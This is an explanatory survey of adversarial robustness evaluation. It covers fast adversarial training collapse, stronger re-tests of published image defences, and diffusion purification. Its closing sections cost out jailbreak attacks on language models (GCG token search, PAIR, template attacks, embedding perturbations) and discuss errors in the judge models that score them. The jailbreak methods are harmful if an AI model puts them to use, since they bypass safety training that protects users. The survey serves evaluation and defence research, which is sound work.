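The pattern was different on ImageNet. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at limits of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM training with a random start collapsed at 6/255, leaving a robust accuracy of 0.1%. These runs were not repeated because that would have taken too much computation, so chance may have affected the results.

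### Detecting a collapse

A developer who measured only FGSM accuracy would mistake a collapse for a major improvement, because FGSM accuracy doubles when the network collapses. If they kept the version of the network with the highest FGSM accuracy, they would keep a collapsed one. Any test that uses the training attack has the same problem, because training lowers the loss under that attack whether or not the network becomes robust.

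A stronger attack can reveal the problem with very little computation. Wong and colleagues run five-step PGD on a single batch of 128 training images after each epoch, which takes 1,280 passes, compared with about 200,000 for an epoch of FGSM training. If accuracy under PGD suddenly drops, the developer stops training and keeps an earlier version of the model. With plain FGSM, this produced a model with 38.9% robust accuracy, but its accuracy on unchanged images was only 71.1% because training had ended too soon.

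### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Later methods of prevention need much less computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign by comparing logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time. They then dropped the comparison and only added noise to the images. *SORA* (2026) groups current remedies into those that add randomness, those that add a penalty to the loss, and those that adapt the attack's step size.

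The cause of the collapse is still under debate. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links it to training images whose loss decreases when they are attacked. A few of these images appear before the collapse, so penalising them might prevent it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the attack's perturbation as the trigger. These accounts may well describe different aspects of the same event.

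It is easier to establish whether the remedies work. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, using the same settings and three runs for each. The table shows a selection. Weight averaging, mentioned in the first row, uses a running average of the network's weights.

| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
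|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| NuAT (penalises inconsistent outputs) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| N-FGSM (larger random start) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| ELLE (penalises curvature) | 77.8% | 32.5% | 49 |

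N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign but takes a third of the time, no more than plain FGSM. NuAT comes within half a point of PGD training and takes 42% of the time. These networks were not trained with AutoAttack, so the results are good evidence that one-step training can now produce nearly as much robustness as PGD training on this dataset.

Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that was most accurate under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, so the table does not show how often each method collapsed. A network that collapsed late in training could still score well, which probably explains why plain FGSM scores 37.3% here instead of zero. The FGSM network also has low accuracy on unchanged images, like the network that Wong and colleagues kept from collapsing by stopping training early.

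ELLE's results suggest that selecting by PGD can also go wrong. Its AutoAttack accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points over the three runs, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. By the same arithmetic, the bad run would have scored about 47% under ten-step PGD, 37% under 50-step PGD and 25% under the constraint relaxation attack, CR. A network with almost no robustness would then have passed a PGD evaluation, and even CR, which did better than AutoAttack on most RobustBench models, would have missed most of the problem.

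A developer who tries a new one-step method should therefore run AutoAttack on the trained network. If the network has 50% robust accuracy, the straight-line estimate is that AutoAttack needs about 50 million passes to test all 10,000 images, compared with about 20 million for 100 epochs of FGSM training. Testing 1,000 images would take 5 million passes and easily reveal a drop from 47% to 3%.

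## Published defences attacked again

Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of researchers used stronger attacks to retest defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly every published robust accuracy they checked was too high, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. Some of the original attacks ran for too few steps, but more often they used a poor loss function or an unusable gradient. Many of the stronger attacks took little additional computation.

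### Three rounds of re-testing

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied the nine papers at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims, one of which was modest (16% robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.015).

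An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless showed that all thirteen defences it examined were less robust than claimed. Its attacks used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

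Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had published. The difference was between 2 and 7 points for about half the models, but it was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. A single APGD run with cross-entropy, which takes 200 passes per image, gave a lower figure than the published one for 21 models. The targeted runs, with 1,800 passes, did so for 45. Croce and Hein note that the original evaluations had used about as much computation as AutoAttack on average, so a lack of computation can't generally explain the differences.

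The table lists ten defences from the first two rounds. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of about 8/255, except that random resizing was tested on ImageNet and ensemble diversity was tested at a limit of 0.01.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Later attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | 80% | 30% | Approximate gradient |
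| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Approximate gradient |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50% | 0.2% | Average over 20,000 nearby points |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Larger steps, more steps, more starts |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Numerically stable loss |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | under 0.5% | Loss that matches the classifier's rule |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Loss that compares the classes |
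| Random resizing | 33% | 0% | Gradients averaged over fresh random draws |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 44% | Averaged gradients instead of averaged perturbations |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% | Gradients averaged over 40 draws |

### Defences without a usable gradient

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. Most small changes therefore leave the network's output unchanged, and the gradient is zero. The defence's developers attacked it with a version of PGD that works on the encoded values, and their adversarially trained network kept 80% robust accuracy. But they also reported that perturbations computed on a different network reduced the accuracy to 67%, a sign of gradient masking.

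Athalye and colleagues used a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real encoding, and the backward pass replaces each jump with a ramp, whose slope provides a gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but each step still takes two passes. Robust accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so combining the encoding with training on the developers' own weak attack had made the network less robust.

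BPDA can also reduce the computation an attack needs. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its developers dismissed an attack through the whole process because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided computing the exact gradient by treating PixelDefend, in the backward pass, as if it had returned the image unchanged, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

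By contrast, the successful attack on the k-winners-take-all network, whose output changes in jumps, took a great deal of computation. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but it found adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope from 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps, and robust accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left it at 18.5%. The new attack used 2 million evaluations per image, about 200 times the most that AutoAttack uses. This count assumes the black-box attack described in their text, but the printed formula averages gradients, which would take 4 million passes.

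### Too few steps, or steps that were too small

Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. The developers attacked it with PGD and two close relatives, using ten steps of one tenth of the limit each. Ten such steps can move an input value by at most half the width of its allowed range. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack one step at a time:

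| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Changing the step size removed 22 points without any additional computation. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 removed another 16 points and raised the computation from 20 to 500 passes per image, still far below AutoAttack's maximum of 9,700. This is the clearest case among the thirteen of an attack that used too few steps, although the step size mattered more.

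The original paper had used many attacks, but most were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. Brendel and colleagues' attack helped because it searches from the other side of the decision boundary.

### The wrong loss

The error-correcting-codes defence trains several networks to output the digits of a binary code and chooses the class with the nearest codeword. Its implementation applied a sigmoid to each output, took a logarithm, and then took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. Rounding errors in these steps ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a margin loss, which lowered accuracy from 57% to under 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five starts, with 100 steps per start, and counted a success at any step, not just the last. This lowered accuracy to below 5% and took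 9,000 passes per image. The corrected loss accounted for most of the total reduction and required no additional passes.

The Max-Mahalanobis defence assigns each class a fixed point in the network's feature space and classifies an image by the point nearest its features. When the negative distances are used as logits, the highest is near 0 and the rest are near −200, so cross-entropy saturates as it does under defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant had defeated distillation, but here it lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised the distance to each wrong class's point directly, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

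Croce and Hein found an even larger effect of the loss on one CIFAR-10 model, whose developers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. The model's robust accuracy was 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy, but targeted APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero.

A loss can also be easy to maximise but a poor measure of whether an attack is succeeding. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, an attack that raises both by 10 increases this loss from 3 to 13 without changing the prediction, and running it for more steps would not help. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the others, trying each wrong class in turn, and robust accuracy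 fell from 55% to 37%.

They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents evidence that part of the work can be. Its tool, A³, takes reusable components from earlier adaptive attacks and searches for a combination that suits the defence. Liu and colleagues' later attack has the same name but works differently. The 2021 tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences and did about as well on the rest. But a search over known components is unlikely to find a flaw that takes a new idea to expose, as the flaw in the Max-Mahalanobis defence did before anyone had attacked the distances directly.

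### Randomised defences

A randomised defence alters the image or the network afresh each time it classifies something. The gradient from one random draw is then a noisy guide to the next. The standard remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n draws:

∇ₓE[L(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓLᵢ(x),

where Lᵢ is the loss under the i-th draw. The noise in the average falls with the square root of n, while the computation rises in proportion to n. With 40 draws, an attack takes 40 times as many passes for about a sixth of the noise.

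The random resizing defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image by a random amount and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the developers called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible". They tested the defence against an attack that used a small fixed set instead, and accuracy stayed at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfits to the chosen set. An attacker can approximate the average over all combinations by drawing new ones at random at each step. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted it as successful on an image only if the model misclassified that image ten times out of ten.

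For some defences, the earlier test averaged the wrong quantity. Mixup inference blends the image with randomly chosen other images and averages the network's outputs. Its developers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, but an average of failed attacks is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends within each attack step. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% reported for the same network without the defence.

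Attacking ME-Net did need more computation. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers had tested it using BPDA and several restarts, but had not averaged gradients within a step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at every step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15% on an ordinary network and from 50% to 32% on an adversarially trained one. With 200 steps, this attack would take 16,000 passes per image. Adversarial training alone gives more than 40% accuracy on this architecture, so adding ME-Net had made it less effective, as thermometer encoding had.

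Croce and Hein ran nine tests with AutoAttack's version for randomised models. In all nine, accuracy was lower than the defences' developers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Averaging over a defence's randomness (EOT) does not help much if the attack's objective is unsuitable. Another defence adds noise to the image and rejects it if the logits change suspiciously. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. PGD with EOT did not help much, because PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, which makes the attack detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class, which reduced detection to 17%, and to 0% when they added EOT.

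### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. As a defence, it first adds noise to the input,

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where z is random Gaussian noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. It then removes the noise in many small steps, ideally along with the adversarial perturbation, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

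Computing the exact gradient means backpropagating through every denoising step. With 100 denoising steps and an attack that averages ten draws at each of its 100 steps, attacking one image takes 100,000 forward runs of the diffusion network and at least as many backward runs. The memory needed to store all the intermediate results is another obstacle.

Evaluators have therefore used shortcuts. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most papers on these defences treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. DiffPure, the best known of these defences, used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does poorly against diffusion purifiers. BPDA skips the defence in the backward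 pass, which is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression because they leave an image nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

A defence can look more robust than it is when the attack is hard to carry out. *DiffAttack* (2023) finds that a moderate number of diffusion steps gives higher robust accuracy than a small number, and attributes this to gradients being easier to compute with fewer steps. If that is right, at least part of the higher score reflects the attack's limitations. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that increasing the time needed to find each adversarial example from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

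#### Errors in the exact gradient

Checkpointing makes it possible to compute exact gradients with limited memory. It stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that step, which takes roughly one additional forward pass. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) report errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, rounding caused the forward and backward passes to use slightly different time steps. Others averaged too few random draws or left out part of the gradient.

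AutoAttack with corrected gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.1% in only 10 steps. Earlier attacks had used up to 100 steps without the corrected gradients, and the best of them had lowered it only to 62.1%.

These tests purified the final image only once, so the result depended partly on chance. Kassis and colleagues also purified each image ten times and counted successes in two ways. The first counts the attack as successful if any of the ten purifications leads to an error, as when an attacker can resubmit the same image. The second takes the majority vote as the model's answer. The table gives robust accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images for DiffPure and for GDMP, a variant in which the input image also guides the denoising.

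| Gradient | DiffPure, any error | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any error | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Earlier checkpointing code | 36.9% | not reported | 31.1% | not reported |
| Corrected checkpointing | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

BPDA did better than the supposedly exact gradient from the earlier code, which should have been a sign that something was wrong. (The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier result comes from PGD and the other two from AutoAttack.)

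The first way of counting is very strict. If each purification has a 20% chance of leading to an error, the chance of at least one error in ten is 89%. The attack also checks for success at every step, so an image can go through 1,000 purifications over 100 steps. An error rate of just 0.1% per purification would then produce at least one error 63% of the time. The majority vote depends less on luck and is a fairer measure of DiffPure, although with 256 images the margin of error on 39.5% is about 6 percentage points.

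The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attack needs second derivatives, which the software doesn't compute by default. Without them, the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the measured robust accuracies were 92.7% and 92.3% with two classifiers, about as high as DiffPure's accuracy on unchanged images. With the missing derivatives restored, the figures fell to 25.8% and 27.7% under majority vote, and below 5% when a single error counted as a successful attack.

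#### A disagreement about averaging

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all random draws can mislead an attack on a diffusion purifier, and propose concentrating on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented this attack with their corrected gradients. Under majority vote, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 38.3%, compared with 39.5% for plain AutoAttack, a difference of three images. It was clearly weaker than AutoAttack on GDMP, where robust accuracy was 25.4% compared with 16.8%. These results suggest that the selective attack's earlier advantage came from faulty gradients in the attacks it was compared with, though the evidence comes from one classifier and the rival group's reimplementation.

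AutoAttack may also be the wrong attack for testing these defences. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) instead uses PGD with exact, averaged gradients, because AutoAttack's version for randomised models has sometimes been weaker against them than its standard version. Some of the remaining protection depends on noise that the attacker cannot predict. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. That attacker has more power than the defences are claimed to resist, so the result does not refute those claims.

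#### Attacks outside the limit, and a reply

Kassis and colleagues also present an attack that changes broad areas of the image smoothly instead of altering pixels separately. With majority voting, DiffPure and GDMP kept between 0% and 3.1% robust accuracy under this attack. The attack limits LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed by a neural network, to 0.05, and does not respect an l-infinity limit. The result therefore shows that these defences are vulnerable to inconspicuous changes, but does not measure their robustness at 8/255.

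*TARO* (2026) presents a purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust against this attack, which again reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%. Because each attack took so much computation, the test used only 64 images, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points for a robust accuracy near 50%. For the same reason, it averaged only 20 random draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on CIFAR-10. Using fewer draws may have weakened the attack on TARO in particular, even though the attack succeeded on the standard purifiers. An independent test with more draws would help settle whether TARO is more robust or only harder to attack.

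### Signs of a failed attack

Many of these failures left signs in the published results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues' cases add others. The table gives an example of each sign from the re-tested defences.

| Sign | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A transferred or gradient-free attack beats the white-box attack | Masked gradients | Thermometer encoding: 67% under transfer, 80% under the white-box attack |
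| The attack fails even with a huge perturbation limit | Broken optimisation | Error-correcting codes: almost 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5 |
| Random perturbations succeed where gradients fail | Useless gradients or an unstable model | A generative classifier: below 50% after a few thousand random tries |
| More steps or restarts lower accuracy a lot | Attack stopped too early | Ensemble diversity: 26% after 10 steps, 10% after 250 |
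| An adaptive attack does worse than a plain one | Poor adaptation | ME-Net: both of the developers' adaptive attacks were weaker than PGD with BPDA |
| Two standard losses give very different success rates | Error in the attack's code | A detector: 8.5% with cross-entropy, 32% with the margin loss |

The remaining two signs on Athalye and colleagues' list are a one-step attack that beats a longer one, which suggests that the longer one got stuck, and a success rate that does not rise when the perturbation limit is increased.

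The second row shows how easily a tester can misread a robustness curve. At a limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, so a model with ten classes can't get much more than 10% right. The developers cited the curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell as the limit grew, but they overlooked that it should have fallen further.

In the last row, the code for PGD's update left out the sign function, so each step barely changed the input when the cross-entropy gradient was tiny.

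Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers have tuned these attacks on existing defences and they may work badly on a new one. They advise evaluators to ask why a defence would stop an attack and change the attack accordingly. Tramèr and colleagues used checks from Carlini and colleagues' guidelines to decide when to stop. On asymmetrical adversarial training, doubling the attack's steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only 1 more point, which is one reason they think their estimate is close to the true value.

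*Indicators of Attack Failure* turns such checks into an automatic procedure. Pintor, Demetrio, Sotgiu and their colleagues classify failures by how they disrupt the attack's optimisation, define six indicators to detect them, and give a protocol for fixing them. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas. Two of the failures they describe were new and affected many popular attack implementations. Automatic checks would probably have prevented wrong claims about several of the defences above. However, they cannot guarantee that an attack is strong, as Popovic and colleagues' defence showed for the customary checks.

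### Which defences researchers re-test

These re-evaluations do not give a reliable failure rate for defences in general, because researchers tend to attack defences that look suspicious or interesting. Attacks that fail to lower a defence's reported robustness are also less likely to be published.

Athalye and colleagues' study is the least prone to selection bias, because it covered every qualifying paper from one conference. Seven of the nine papers relied on masked gradients. If those nine were a random sample of similar papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share relying on masked gradients would be about 40% to 97%.

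Tramèr and colleagues selected defences that illustrated different ideas. They chose one ensemble defence because an earlier ensemble had failed, and ME-Net resembled defences that others had already broken. They also included asymmetrical adversarial training, which they had expected to withstand their attacks, and they did not drop any defence after seeing the results. All thirteen defences failed, which shows that inadequate adaptive tests often passed peer review, but defences selected this way can't be used to estimate the rate among all published defences.

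Croce and Hein could test only models that they could obtain or retrain. Several developers did not reply or could not provide their models, and if those defences were weaker than average, the sample overstates the field's robustness. The errors in reported robustness also varied between defences. The accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, while many of the defences presented as improvements on it scored lower than it did when retested.

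## The cost of testing language models

An image attack can nudge every colour value a little in the direction of the gradient. A language model reads tokens, and there is nothing slightly to one side of a token. The attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to a token's embedding e and use it to estimate what would happen if another token, with embedding e′, took its place:

change in loss ≈ ∇ₑL · (e′ − e).

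In a text attack, the linear approximation behind FGSM has to hold over the whole distance between two tokens. An image attacker can take a shorter step when the estimate is poor, but a text attacker has to replace the whole token. The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to try, and has to run the model on each one to check whether the loss changes as predicted.

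### What a token search costs

The best-known token search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to change one token in a stretch of 20. GCG ranks them all with one backward pass, tests some of the promising ones with forward passes, keeps the best, and repeats.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,565 forward and five backward passes for a short search of this kind, or 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step. Predicting the gradient, as Ciosek and colleagues do, would remove only one of those 514 passes. A full attack has many more steps. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) used 250, which would require 128,500 passes per prompt at 514 passes per step. This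 fits the figure of more than 100,000 model calls in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024).

AutoAttack takes at most 9,700 passes per image, and about 5,900 on average for a model with 60% robust accuracy. The token search takes 13 times that maximum and 22 times that average. Each pass also takes a lot of computation. A forward pass takes roughly 2NL operations for a model with N parameters and an input of L tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion operations to process 100 tokens.

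Testers use fewer prompts to save computation. Xhonneux and colleagues tested on only 40, citing the computation needed for attacks such as GCG. One of their models withstood the attacks on all 40, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

### Blending tokens

A continuous relaxation makes PGD usable again. At each position, the attack uses a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. A gradient step can then shift weight gradually from one token to another. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a forward pass to test actual tokens, instead of more than 500 passes.

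Converting the blend back into tokens is difficult. Suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 4, and the attacker wants an embedding e that minimises (e − 1.6)². Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an average of 1.6 and a loss of zero. But the attacker has to choose one token, and the better one, with embedding 0, has a loss of 2.56.

Geisler and colleagues reduce this error by limiting the Gini index, 1 − Σpᵢ², which forces the weights to concentrate on a few tokens. The index is 0.48 for weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and zero for a single token. In the example, a limit of 0.18 would rule out weights more even than 0.9 and 0.1. At that limit, the loss of the blend would be 1.44, which is closer to the 2.56 that the attacker gets.

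On Vicuna 7B, a chat model from 2023, the attack by Geisler and colleagues ran 28 steps per second, while GCG ran 0.3. After 60 seconds, their attack had succeeded on 87% of prompts and GCG on 83%, a difference too small to be conclusive with 100 prompts. They put the overall speed-up at up to tenfold, far less than the ratio of steps per second, so each relaxed step must achieve less than a GCG step. The limit on the Gini index may not contribute much, since removing it raised the average loss only from 0.078 to 0.085, with standard errors of about 0.01. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024), Chacko, Biswas and colleagues claim a hundredfold speed-up over GCG for another continuous method that ends on valid tokens, but this is their own measurement.

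An attack made of valid tokens may still be impossible to enter as text. When the software converts the tokens to text and back, it may merge characters from neighbouring tokens, and the model then receives different tokens. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for robustness research, describes attacks that work when given as tokens but that no text input can trigger. A tester can check for such attacks without running the model.

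### Perturbing embeddings

An embedding attack changes the embeddings of the input tokens and doesn't convert the result back to tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues shift each token's embedding within an l2 limit. Ten steps of their attack take 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for the short token search in R2D2, an earlier adversarial training method.

"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports that its method takes 299 times less computation than R2D2, but most of this factor comes from training on fewer examples rather than from the cheaper attack. By the published batch sizes and numbers of updates, R2D2 processed 512,000 examples and the newer method 23,040, a factor of 22. The saving per example is only a factor of about 13.5, because R2D2 reuses its adversarial examples over several updates.

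Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model on embeddings, and this helped against text attacks such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR succeeded on 4 of 40 prompts (10%) against their model and on 16 of 40 (40%) against R2D2, a model of the same family.

A model can be more or less robust to attacks on text than to attacks on its embeddings. A successful perturbation usually lands between the embeddings of real tokens, so no text may produce it, and hosted models usually accept only text, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out. A model that withstands every perturbation within a size limit can still fail on text. Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit at 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length. If two embeddings of average length are at right angles, replacing one token with the other moves the embedding by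 141% of that length, at least 14 times the limit.

The link between the two attacks is therefore empirical. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding attack so that evaluation takes less compute. But their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high gives with only four data points.

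*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why training on perturbed embeddings can protect a model against text attacks. In a simplified linear transformer, a bound on the error under text attacks falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. Other researchers hedge by training on both kinds of attack, as in *MixAT* (2025). According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this combined training takes about as long as training on embeddings alone.

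### Comparisons at equal compute

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compares a short version of GCG with PAIR and with an attack that inserts the request into ready-made templates. It counts every operation, including those of the judge model that assesses the replies. The table shows how many trillions of operations per prompt each attack took to reach a 50% success rate on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

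| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model against GCG but hardly against templates. Part of the twentyfold increase for GCG arises because larger models take more computation to run. By their formula for computation and typical text lengths, one GCG step takes about five times as much on the largest model as on the smallest, so only the remaining factor of four reflects resistance. Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the computation by the number of parameters.

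The formula also shows that the judge accounts for about 90% of the computation in the template attack on the 7-billion-parameter model, but a real attacker could read the replies instead of running a judge. The absolute numbers are doubtful. For an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, the formula gives about 246 trillion operations for one GCG step and 36 trillion for one template, while the paper reports reaching 50% success at 59 trillion and 9 trillion. Both reported figures are about a quarter of the formula's, so the ratios between attacks are probably safer to use than the totals.

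More seriously, GCG tested only 128 candidates at each of ten steps, about 1% of the number in the 250-step search above, so its failures are weak evidence of robustness. A longer search might also reverse the finding that safety training made Qwen3-4B easier to break with GCG (67% against 36%).

Beyer and colleagues ask how an attacker should divide computation between searching for a better prompt and generating more replies to the same one. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful reply the next. One step of GCG's search takes as much computation as generating about 92 replies of 256 tokens. The table gives success rates on 100 prompts. Its first column of numbers, calculated from that ratio, gives computation as the equivalent number of replies.

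| Attack | Computation | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeper alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 steps, 1 reply | 23,001 | 20% | 37% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 steps, 50 replies | 510 | 44% | 46% | 7% | 4% |
| 250 steps, 50 replies | 23,050 | 87% | 79% | 11% | 52% |

The last two models have additional defences. Five steps with 50 replies did at least as well as 250 steps with one reply on all four models, and used about a forty-fifth of the computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, 50 replies with no search also gave 46%, so the first five steps apparently added nothing. The search matters most on the Llama 2 model, where 50 replies achieve little until the search has run for longer.

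If each reply to a prompt has a 2% chance of being harmful, at least one of 50 replies will be harmful 64% of the time. A success rate therefore means little without the number of replies, just as robust accuracy means little without the perturbation limit. The ranking of models can also depend on this number. Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply per prompt and less robust with 50, although an 8-point difference on 100 prompts could be due to chance.

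### Errors by the judge

A successful attack on an image classifier is easy to verify, but a judge may label a language model's harmless reply as harmful and so count a failed attack as a success. The share of prompts on which an attack is recorded as failing is then no longer an upper bound on robustness. A weak search makes the model look more robust than it is, while the judge's false positives make it look less robust, and the tester can't tell from that share alone which error is larger.

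*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models. One judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged every one of these replies as harmful. Human labellers agreed for only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to this number, but it also says that the number of replies falls from the most harmless rating to the most harmful, which is possible only if most were harmless.)

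On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The subset is hard because it leaves out every reply that StrongREJECT classified as harmless, including the plain refusals. The judges' accuracy over all replies is probably much higher.

Replies that are hard to judge determine the result when an attack draws thousands of replies and needs only one to be flagged as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 10,000 harmless replies will almost always produce at least one false success. In one comparison in the paper, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest once each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged replies that were actually harmful.

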